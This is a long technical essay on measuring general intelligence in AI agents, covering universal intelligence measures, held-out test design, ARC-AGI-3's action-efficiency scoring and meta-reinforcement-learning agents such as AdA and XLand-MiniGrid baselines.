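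Chollet also gives each task a value. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to tasks irrelevant to human experience. A person's judgement therefore largely determines how much each task counts, whereas Legg and Hutter use program length for this.

Neither measure can be computed as defined. Finding K(μ) requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter's sum also has infinitely many terms. Chollet's definitions use the same theory of program length, and some of them refer to the best program a system could produce after the best possible training.

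Practical tests can measure parts of these ideals. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* connects Chollet's idea of efficiency to the number of actions an agent takes compared with people. The action count measures experience within a game, but not what the agent knew beforehand.

### Why a test has to favour some worlds

A designer could weight a finite set of worlds equally, but if the set contains every possibility, learning gives an agent no advantage. Suppose an agent has to guess three binary digits one at a time and sees the right answer after each guess. Any first guess is right in four of the eight possible sequences. Whatever the agent concludes from the first digit, its second guess is right in half of the remaining sequences, and the same is true of the third. Every agent therefore averages 1.5 correct guesses, whether it looks for patterns, always guesses zero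 or bets against any pattern it finds. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

If every possible rule in a grid world were equally likely at every moment, an agent that had seen a ball and a square produce a key would have no reason to expect a key the next time.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a related result that doesn't depend on averaging. If two agents choose different actions after the same history, some computable environment leads both to that point, then gives one the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Another environment does the reverse. So no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one.

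### How the reference machine affects the score

Legg and Hutter's weighting avoids this problem by favouring simple worlds, but what counts as simple depends on the reference machine. A world built from lists has a short description in a programming language designed for lists and may need a longer one in another language. Switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for an object that takes millions of bits to describe, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

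Leike and Hutter show how strongly the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. They imagine an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and another leads to no reward ever. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the original proportions. This still satisfies the formal requirements, since every environment has some weight. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, while one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other environments.

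Such constructions can push any agent's score close to zero, even that of AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score under its own weighting. They can also bring the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top.

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these results unnatural, but they know of no accepted way to pick a natural one. A designer could require a short translation to some trusted machine, but would then have to choose that machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help AIXI when a bad weighting keeps it from learning to act well. However, this changes the agent rather than the test, and exploration cannot help if the first action has already determined the outcome.

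A grid-world generator also makes some worlds more likely than others. XLand-MiniGrid often produces worlds in which objects combine into other objects, and it cannot produce most other computable worlds. A high score on it means the agent learns well when worlds are weighted this way.

### Drawing programs at random

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates many programs by choosing bits at random, lets the agent interact with each one and averages the rewards. The chance of generating a particular program of length l is 2^(−l), so each short program is more likely to come up than each long one, and the test doesn't need to calculate complexity.

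Legg and Veness adapt BF, a minimal programming language, as their reference machine. Its eight symbols are instructions to move along a tape of memory cells, change the current cell, read, write, or start or end a loop. On each turn the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward and an observation. Because some programs never stop, each turn is limited to 1,000 computing steps, and about 90% of programs stay within that limit. Legg and Veness also discard programs that lack an instruction to read or to write. They run each program once as it is and once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

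Legg and Veness tested a random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. Q-learning is a simple method that estimates how good each action is in each situation and updates its estimates after every step. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and planning with it. In runs of 100,000 turns, the scores followed the order that Legg and Veness expected, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order. Changing the number of symbols or the order of reward and observation made little difference, but Legg and Veness tried only this one basic machine.

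Even after filtering, almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols not very interesting and could not understand many of those with around 30. To make better use of computing time, they sampled more from the types of program where scores varied most and corrected the average for this.

### When Q-learning matched people

The goal of the anYnt project, led from Valencia, was a test that people, animals and machines could all take. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning. Each world was a network of three to nine cells, and actions moved the agent between cells along randomly generated connections. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved through the network in repeating patterns. The agent earned a positive reward for sharing a cell with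 Good and a negative one for sharing a cell with Evil, but it wasn't told which was which.

Twenty students and staff from a university department each played seven worlds, for a total of 350 steps. Q-learning played the same worlds. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506).

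The finding is real but limited. There were only twenty pairs of results, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true lead of about 0.05 for people or 0.09 for Q-learning is still possible. The experimenters had also tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings, each in 1,000 sessions on random worlds, while the people got only the instructions. In Chollet's terms, the tuning gave the program knowledge that its score does not reflect.

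Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They blamed the distribution of worlds, which made simple patterns common and rich interaction impossible. Their follow-up, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), gives more reasons: the worlds were small enough for Q-learning to store estimates for all their states, Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and nothing learned in one world helped in the next. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

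These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. It does show that a distribution with a respectable mathematical basis can leave out much of what people are good at.

In the follow-up, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also question the practice of favouring simple worlds. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, an environment with a complexity of one bit would make up half of all draws. If the designer removed repeats, the sample would be almost a list of environments from the simplest upwards. They doubt that an agent which solves everything below 20 bits and nothing above is more intelligent than one which does reasonably well everywhere.

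The project used networks instead of grids because people and many animals have a built-in sense of direction and distance, which would give them an advantage on a grid. Artificial agents could get the same advantage from built-in code without becoming more intelligent. Chollet accepts such built-in knowledge in a test of human-like intelligence, as long as the designer states it and both the people and the artificial agents have it. A grid test therefore compares learning among agents that already know about space, and an agent without this knowledge starts at a disadvantage.

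### Counting rules and counting structures

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor measure of how much of the space of learnable procedures it covers, because a single kind of rule can generate many tasks. Suppose a rule turns two neighbouring objects into a third that differs from both. The 70 objects of XLand-MiniGrid form 70 × 69 ÷ 2 = 2,415 pairs, and each pair has 68 possible products, so there are 2,415 × 68 = 164,220 rules of this kind.

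All of these rules have the form "X beside Y makes Z", and swapping the labels turns any one of them into any other. An agent that knows this form only has to find out which objects fill the three places, and about 17 bits of information are enough to specify them.

Lengthening the chains increases their number much faster than their variety. Suppose the product of the first rule must then combine with a fourth object to make a fifth. There are 67 choices for the fourth object and 66 for the fifth, so the number of chains is 164,220 × 67 × 66, or about 726 million. These chains also share a single structure. XLand-MiniGrid has other structures, but its eleven kinds of rule and fourteen kinds of goal allow at most 154 pairings of a rule kind with a goal kind.

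The size of the catalogue hardly affects the search within a level either. If four objects are on the grid, the agent has six pairs to try, whether the generator chose them from 70 objects or 7,000.

New labels are still useful because they stop an agent from succeeding by memorizing that a ball and a square make a key. They test whether the agent can fill in a known pattern with new facts, but not whether it can learn a new pattern.

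### What makes a hidden rule hard

To find out which structures are hard to learn, an experimenter needs rules that differ in only one respect. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) introduced the sorting game with four corner buckets for this purpose. Each rule consists of entries that list shapes, colours and positions, along with the buckets that accept matching pieces. An entry can expire after a certain number of successful moves, so the rule can change during play. After each move, the player learns only whether the bucket accepted the piece.

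Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, began with four rules:

| Rule | Where the next piece must go | What the player must use |
|---|---|---|
| Shape Match | The bucket assigned to its shape | The piece's shape |
| Quadrant Nearby | The bucket nearest to its quarter of the board | The piece's position |
| Bottom-left then Top-right | These two buckets in turn | The last successful move |
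| Clockwise | The next bucket clockwise | The last successful move |

A random move has a one in four chance of being correct under each of them, so a filter that measured only the success of random play would rate them as equally hard.

About 25 people played each rule. Two learning algorithms, REINFORCE and DQN, each started from scratch 50 times per rule. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, while DQN estimates the value of each action. The experimenters checked whether the human players made ten correct moves in a row. Someone guessing at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting any given ten moves right.

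The order of difficulty was different for people and algorithms. Pulick and colleagues also tested colour versions of the shape rules. The algorithms got the same results with colours as with shapes, and people got very similar results with both. This supports the point about labels, since swapping one feature for another with the same structure hardly changed the difficulty.

They then tested more general versions of the rules. One rule is more general than another if it allows every strategy that works without errors under the other, plus some more. For example, one version of Clockwise accepts any piece in any bucket on every second move, so a player who goes clockwise all the way round still makes no mistakes.

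People found the more general versions of the changing rules harder, even though these versions have more solutions. A likely reason is that a free move always succeeds, so its success gives no information about the rule and may seem to support a wrong theory.

Difficulty also depends on the information the learner receives. The full history of a game is too large for these algorithms, so Pulick and colleagues gave them various summaries of it. No summary worked best for every rule. A designer therefore can't rank rules by difficulty in a way that holds for every learner, much as Leike and Hutter found no neutral way to rank environments by simplicity.

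### What the rule languages leave out

Because XLand-MiniGrid's generator uses each object only once in a tree, a chain of rules never returns to its start, and the solution is always a finite list of things to fetch and put together. Small changes to the 25-cell example would go beyond this:

- **A loop:** the agent has to keep bringing balls to the square until it turns yellow, and the number needed varies.
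- **A counter:** the key appears after the ball has touched the square once for every pyramid on the grid.
- **Memory:** the ball and the square make a key only if the agent has already visited the top row.
- **Another agent:** someone else moves the square away whenever the agent approaches with the ball.

A designer could imitate a short count with existing rules by having one object turn into a second and the second into a third. This takes a new object for every number and cannot express a general rule such as "once for every pyramid".

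The other tests cover more of these features, though often in a restricted form:

| Feature | XLand-MiniGrid | Game of Hidden Rules | anYnt prototype | AIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | No | Repeating bucket sequences | Repeating movement patterns | Yes |
| Counters | No | Number of successful moves | Only the place in a pattern | Yes |
| Memory of past events | Only what the objects show | Earlier successful moves | Only the place in a pattern | Earlier actions |
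| Other agents | No | No | Two, which ignore the player | Possible, but unlikely by chance |

BF programs can express every feature in the table, within the limits on computing time, but a random program is very unlikely to contain a sensible opponent or a helpful partner. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found it very difficult to create social behaviour by generating agents from scratch. The trade-off between variety and quality applies here too. XLand-MiniGrid's narrow rule language reliably produces solvable puzzles, but only of the kinds its designers thought of.

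Adding another kind of rule would therefore improve coverage more than adding another million rulesets. An agent could solve every ruleset in XLand-MiniGrid without having to count or predict what another agent will do.

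## How training and test worlds are separated and scored

To rule out memorization, designers hold some worlds out of training and test the agent only on those. What a good result shows depends on how much the held-out worlds differ from the training worlds and on what the score measures.

### Four degrees of novelty

The table lists four kinds of held-out test, from least to most demanding. A rule primitive is a basic kind of rule, such as "two neighbouring objects become a third", that designers combine into rulesets.

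| What is new in the test | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the levels | Procgen | The agent did more than memorize routes. |
| Combinations of known primitives | Four validation games in WITNESS | It can use known rules together in ways it never practised. |
| The primitives | Four other validation games in WITNESS | It can discover a kind of rule that its training did not contain. |
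| Most of the mechanics, by design | The private games of ARC-AGI-3 | Its success doesn't depend on a close resemblance to games its developers could study. |

One generator builds all the XLand-MiniGrid rulesets from the same kinds of rules and goals, so a random split tests agents on new combinations of these at most. Many test rulesets probably differ from at least one training ruleset only in their objects.

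Ning and colleagues test new combinations of the rules in their 22 training games separately from new primitives. An agent that did well on the combinations but badly on the primitives would have learned a set of rules rather than a way of finding rules. However, the two groups may also differ in difficulty, because the four combination games use rules from the published video game, while the four primitive games came from the generator. The test games are also held out only from Ning and colleagues' own training, and a language model may already have read about the video game's rules.

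The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of its 135 games. It uses 55 to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones. The foundation chose this split because it believes developers' models had already seen a lot of material resembling its earlier puzzles. As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

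The private games are also harder for both people and AI, so a lower score on them could reflect poor generalization or just greater difficulty.

Developers can make a similar split themselves. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) describes a program that analyses each screen of a game for a language model, and tests it on 23 public games that were not used to design it. The program reconstructed the grids perfectly, but its guesses from a single screen about what each object was for were right only 6% to 50% of the time.

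### Procgen and the number of training levels

Even new levels of familiar games were hard for agents in 2019. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the sixteen Procgen games and measured the generalization gap, the difference between an agent's score on its training levels and its score on new ones. For each game, they trained agents on sets ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on other levels. Training ran for 200 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

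Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game. *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the suite, reports that they needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalized at all. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised the training score too. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set acts as a curriculum, with some levels preparing the agent for others.

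The gap can be misleading without the scores behind it. In some games it was small only because the agents played badly everywhere.

A second experiment imitated the older Atari tests. The agents always played the levels in the same order and went back to the first one whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

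Training on one game took about 24 hours of GPU time, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, near the point where generalization starts. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a NeurIPS 2020 competition that covered both learning speed and generalization.

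Later tests such as WITNESS and ARC-AGI-3 hold out the rules as well as the levels. Language models also made the gap between training and test scores harder to measure, since outsiders don't know what a commercial model was trained on and have no training score to compare with. Agents can also play new levels well without having learned the intended goal. In a later experiment with CoinRun, agents ran skilfully through new levels but often ignored the coin they were supposed to collect.

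### What a success rate hides

The simplest score is the share of levels an agent completes, but it can be the same for an agent that learns and one that doesn't.

Suppose five levels share one hidden rule. Each level has the same ten objects, and the same pair always makes the key that ends the level. Testing a pair takes 8 actions, wrong pairs do nothing, and the limit is 400 actions per level. One agent tries pairs in random order until it finds the right one, then remembers it for later levels. Another agent searches from scratch in every level. There are 45 possible pairs, so a search takes 23 tries on average and 45 at most. Since 45 tries take 360 actions, both agents always finish within the limit.

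| | Agent that remembers | Agent that always searches |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average actions in level 1 | 184 | 184 |
| Average actions in each later level | 8 | 184 |
| Average total | 216 | 920 |

A tighter limit would reveal the second agent's weakness. With 100 actions, it could test 12 pairs and would complete only 27% of levels. But the first agent would fail level 1 just as often, before it had a fair chance to learn the rule.

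Reward has the same weakness if the agent earns it only for finishing. Where games also pay out for other things, designers have to put their rewards on a common scale. Cobbe and colleagues use

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R is the agent's average reward and the other two values are rough lower and upper bounds for the game. If the bounds are 2 and 12, an agent that averages 7 scores 0.5.

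A designer can also measure how much an agent improves over repeated attempts. In the example, one agent saves 176 actions after the first level and the other saves none. This score is closer to what people mean by learning, but it can also mislead. It can underrate an agent that guesses the rule at once and so has little room to improve, and it may overrate one that gets used to the controls without learning the rule.

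Brute force also works in real tests. In a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the two leading entries tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The winner, a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen, completed 18 levels.

### Counting actions with RHAE

The foundation scores agents by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), which compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need on their first try. The score adapts a measure from robot navigation that combines success with path length.

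Suppose people need h actions for a level and the agent completes it in a actions. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. If people need 10 actions, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of two fractions:

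(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The second fraction is a ceiling, so an agent can't make up for missing levels by being very fast on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

Here is a full case with five levels:

| Level (weight) | Human actions | Agent's actions | (h / a)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
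| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46. Dividing this by the total weight of 15 gives 43.1%, which is the game score because it is below the ceiling of 10/15. The success rate would be 80%.

An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then stops scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it were twice as fast as people on those levels, its score would be 46% before the ceiling is applied and 40% after.

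The foundation's examples have five levels too, but its real games have at least six. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes programs to model unknown games. In a ten-level game, matching people on the first three levels earns a score of 6/55, or about 11%.

The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the cap of 1.15. Its equation caps the ratio h / a before squaring, so a level score could reach 1.15², or about 1.32. Its text gives a maximum of 115%, which puts the cap after squaring. ARC Prize's documentation also sets the highest level score at 1.15, and the formulas given by Banwait and by Ning and colleagues apply the cap after squaring, so the paper's equation is almost certainly a mistake.

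Whether the cap applies before or after squaring would matter for strong agents. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on the first four of five levels. If the cap applies after squaring, the agent can use about 20% more actions than people on the last level and still score 100% for the game. If it applies before squaring, the agent could use 68% more. Either way, an agent can score 100% without matching people on every level, contrary to what ARC Prize claimed when it published its human data.

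To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that needs 100 actions where people need 10 would therefore score 0% on that level instead of 1%. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true if the agent would have stayed that slow on later levels. But an agent might need six times the human count on level 2, while it works out the rules, and match people on the other four levels. It would score 87% without the cutoff and 7% with it.

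### Where the human baseline comes from

The foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Each person received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. They tried about nine games each, with one attempt of up to 30 minutes per game. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. For the preview, the foundation had records of people playing online, but it decided not to base scores on them because it couldn't be sure that a recorded first game was the player's first, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains.

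When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its baseline was the second-best of about ten human players. ARC Prize left out the best player to avoid outliers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% the same day.

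ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because at least one level made players choose early without knowing which option led to the shortest solution. With a baseline as strict as the second-best player, one unlucky choice could ruin the score. It said it changed the cap because, under the old one, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

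The new baseline is the upper median of the people who completed the level. With four or five finishers, that is the third-best, as ARC Prize explains. With two or three, it is still the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which counts most, so the change should not have affected those levels' baselines.

Because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, it is also higher than ordinary human performance. ARC Prize calls its games 100% solvable by humans because at least two players completed each one, which was the minimum it required. In the published data for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user estimated from the paper's charts that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The estimate is rough, but the completion rate makes an average well below 100%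 plausible.

Other tests also call their score RHAE but use different baselines. For WITNESS, Ning and colleagues use the average of successful plays by members of their own team who did not know the rules, so a score of 30% on WITNESS doesn't mean the same as 30% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Objections to the formula

momom2 objects that squaring punishes below-human performance for no good reason and makes the score informative mainly near the human level. The foundation replies in its paper that without squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, which would blur the line between good and mediocre play.

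Squaring can also change which agent scores higher. An agent that completes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches people on three levels and gets no further scores 40%. Without squaring, the first agent would score 50% and the second would still score 40%. I don't think either order is obviously right. The formula favours agents that learn quickly when they learn at all, and users should know that this is a design choice.

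The cap hides differences among agents that use at least about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, because they all receive the same maximum score. In one of Banwait's runs on the public games, the agent used a median of 0.77 times the human count, so it reached the cap on at least half of the levels it completed. Without a cap, a few very short solutions can dominate the average. When Ning and colleagues calculated scores over the first five levels without caps, several models averaged more than 150%, although none scored above 37% with caps, and the model that had led with caps dropped to fourth place.

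Researchers also compare each agent's solution with the shortest possible one, which doesn't depend on who took part in the human tests. But the shortest solution assumes that the player already knows the rules, so this score penalizes even the exploration needed to learn them.

Banwait points out that counting only actions rewards agents for doing as much computation as possible between moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the runs on the 55 games used for company models cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, or roughly $315 to $905 per game. People cost about $13 per game before bonuses. An agent can also build a copy of the game in code and do its brute-force search there, where moves aren't counted. This only works if the copy has the right rules, though, and the agent still needs real actions to learn them. The action count is therefore a fair measure of how much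 experience an agent needed, but it doesn't measure the total effort.

The score also doesn't separate learning from perception. Banwait gave the same language model the first level of one game in different forms, with the same rules. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the screen as a table of numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. This was a single trial on one level, so the exact numbers mean little.

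Even a full record of a player's actions may not show what the player has learned. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who keeps pushing an object could be running an experiment, carrying out a solution or sticking to a wrong idea. To tell these apart, they asked 64 people to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3.

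## How agents trained by reinforcement learning acquire new rules

Agents that learn only from rewards acquire new rules through meta-reinforcement learning, in which they train on many different tasks so that they learn to adapt quickly to a new one.

### Training an agent to learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning on one ruleset produces an agent that knows that ruleset. Meta-reinforcement learning changes the procedure as follows:

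1. Draw a ruleset from the training set.
2. Let the agent play several episodes under it. The world resets after each episode, but the agent keeps its memory.
3. Add up the reward from all the episodes.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that actions which led to a high total become more likely, then clear the memory.
5. Repeat with other rulesets, usually thousands of them in parallel.

After training, the agent's weights stay fixed. In a new world, only the contents of its memory change, so any improvement from one episode to the next is in-context learning. Researchers call the basic method RL² because a slow learning process, which changes the weights, produces a fast one, which changes the contents of the memory.

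Training looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E [ Σᵢ Σₜ r(i, t) ], with each action drawn from π_θ(a | h).

r(i, t) is the reward at step t of episode i, and E is the average over rulesets and over chance events during play. The history h contains all the agent's observations, actions and rewards since its first episode under the current ruleset. A reward in the fifth episode counts as much as one in the first, so an action that earns nothing now can be worth taking if it helps the agent later. In practice, most training programs discount later rewards somewhat.

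Suppose an agent has time for only one of two plans in each episode. It can carry the pyramid to a corner, which always earns 0.6, or put the ball beside the square, which earns 1 if a key appears. Half of the training worlds follow rule A, under which a key appears 90% of the time, and the other half follow rule B, under which it appears 10% of the time.

At first the agent has no evidence, so the ball is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average, less than the pyramid. If the agent tries the ball anyway and a key appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of rule A:

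P(A | key) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Using the ball now has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the agent should use it again. If no key appears, the probability of rule A falls to 0.1 and the ball's expected reward falls to 0.18, so the agent should switch to the pyramid, which has an expected reward of 0.6. Both outcomes are equally likely, so each later episode earns (0.82 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.71 on average.

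| Number of episodes | Always the pyramid | Ball first, then whichever looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.89 |

Exploring is a mistake when the agent has only one episode, slightly better than not exploring when it has two, and clearly better when it has ten. An agent that keeps updating its belief after the second episode can do slightly better still.

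The agent learns to act as if it were updating a belief by Bayes' rule, without being programmed to. Training favours the networks that get the most reward, and a network that acts this way gets more. The starting belief of 0.5 comes from how often each rule occurred in training. A rule that never occurred would start at zero, and under Bayes' rule no observation can raise a probability from zero.

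### DeepMind's XLand agents

DeepMind first tried training on a very large range of goals, with no hidden rules. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, whose worlds contain movable objects and up to three players. A task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something, using "and" and "or". For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent has 900 steps, or two minutes, and earns one point for each step on which its goal is met.

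The agent knew its goal, and the physics never changed, so the test was whether it could pursue a goal it had not practised. After training on 700,000 games, it earned some reward in every evaluation task that people could solve, although this is easy to achieve because one step in the right state is enough. It also played Capture the Flag well without having trained on that game. When the agent had no good plan, it often moved things around until the world happened to match its goal. This works only if the agent can recognize success, which it could do because it knew the goal.

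Bauer, Baumli and colleagues introduced hidden rules two years later in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, which added the kind of rule that XLand-MiniGrid later copied. A task can hide a whole rule, one object wherever it appears in the rules, or just the relation, so that the agent knows a sphere and a cube must be in some arrangement but not which. The agent can always see the goal. XLand 2.0 contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, though as with XLand-MiniGrid, most of that number comes from swapping objects and layouts.

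In training, AdA played each task for one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each. Every episode of a task started from the same state, except for the direction the agent faced. AdA could therefore improve by remembering where things were as well as by working out the rules, and its scores don't distinguish between the two. XLand-MiniGrid avoids this problem by moving the objects at each reset.

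AdA's ability to adapt depended heavily on its memory. It uses a Transformer-XL, a relative of the networks behind language models, which stores results from earlier steps and uses them to choose each action. Its standard memory covers about 1,800 steps, or six of the longest episodes. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the whole past into one summary of fixed size, failed to adapt in these tasks. Bauer and colleagues closed most of the gap by also giving the recurrent network access to 64 stored states.

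The choice of training tasks also mattered, because most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of finding tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The simpler one runs both the agent and a player that does nothing on a task, and accepts the task only if their scores meet certain conditions. The other, prioritized level replay, keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the best it could get. Part of the time, the agent trains on tasks from the archive. The rest of the time, the program tries out a new task and, if its regret is high enough, replaces the archive's lowest-regret task with it. The program estimates regret from the last episode only, so it selects tasks on which the agent still does badly after it has had time to learn.

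Both methods did far better than drawing tasks at random, and replay was the better of the two, especially over many episodes. The tasks they selected became more complicated as AdA improved, although neither method selects tasks for being complicated.

### How AdA compared with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution and on 30 single-player tasks written by hand. They scored AdA on each task by its reward in the last episode, relative to the reward of a copy of AdA with extra training on the test tasks. AdA's score rose with more episodes on more than 80% of the 1,000 tasks.

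One of the handwritten tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, has a dead end like those in XLand-MiniGrid. In its first episodes, AdA tried different combinations until it either found the solution or reached the dead end. In later episodes, it chose the right objects and took shorter routes. Given eight episodes, it performed nearly as well as the specially trained copy.

People played the same 30 tasks, and they and AdA improved at similar rates. It is harder to tell who played better, because the human players complained of lag. To allow for this, Bauer and colleagues also scaled each group's results to that group's own best score, but this removes any overall difference in skill along with the effect of the lag. The similar rates of improvement support the claim in the paper's title that AdA adapts on a human timescale. They don't show that AdA needs as little total experience as people do, since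 it had already practised for 100 billion steps, the equivalent of more than a century of play.

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, but AdA could not. Situations that require this are extremely rare in XLand. People failed some other tasks that AdA solved, probably because they found the controls too awkward.

Bauer and colleagues varied the transformer's size from 6 million to 265 million parameters and found that larger networks adapted better. The gains were largest with many episodes and on the tasks where AdA did worst. But when trained from scratch, the largest network did worse than one with 23 million parameters. It overtook the smaller network only after imitating it for the first four billion steps.

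More diverse training tasks also helped. A pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, particularly for the larger of two networks. The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games (a goal plus rules), while the large one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Since both numbers changed at once, the experiment doesn't show whether AdA benefited from more rules or only from more worlds in which to practise them.

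### Results on XLand-MiniGrid

Nikulin and colleagues used RL² to train a much simpler agent, a recurrent network, on the public grid version. Its task was harder than AdA's in one respect, because it was given neither the rules nor the goal. Each world had 13 by 13 cells and four rooms. They tested the agent for 25 episodes on each of 4,096 rulesets.

Nikulin and colleagues recommend judging agents by the 20th percentile, the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of rulesets. If an agent scores 1 on seven rulesets out of ten and 0 on the other three, its average is 0.7 but its 20th percentile is 0. The average mostly reflects the easy rulesets. The tested agent was far from optimal on both measures, and its 20th percentile was lower than its average.

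The agent remained well short of optimal play on the hardest benchmark even after one trillion training steps, 100 times the normal number. That run took three days on eight graphics processors, while a normal run of 10 billion steps took three to five hours on one.

The agent's design may explain some of this. It has the plain recurrent memory that failed in XLand, and it trains on rulesets drawn at random. It also discounts future rewards by 1% per step. A failed episode lasts 507 steps on this grid, and over that span the discount reduces a reward to about 0.6% of its value. The agent therefore has very little incentive to explore in one episode so that it can do better in the next, which is the behaviour the training is supposed to produce.

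To test generalization, Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on only three kinds of goal: holding an object, standing next to one, and having two objects next to each other. They tested the agents on the other kinds. Scores were much lower, even on the trivial benchmark, which has no rules to learn. Some of the new goals are stricter versions of familiar ones, such as having one object directly above another, and an agent that experiments a lot will sometimes achieve them by accident. Others, such as standing on one particular cell, are unlike any of the training goals.

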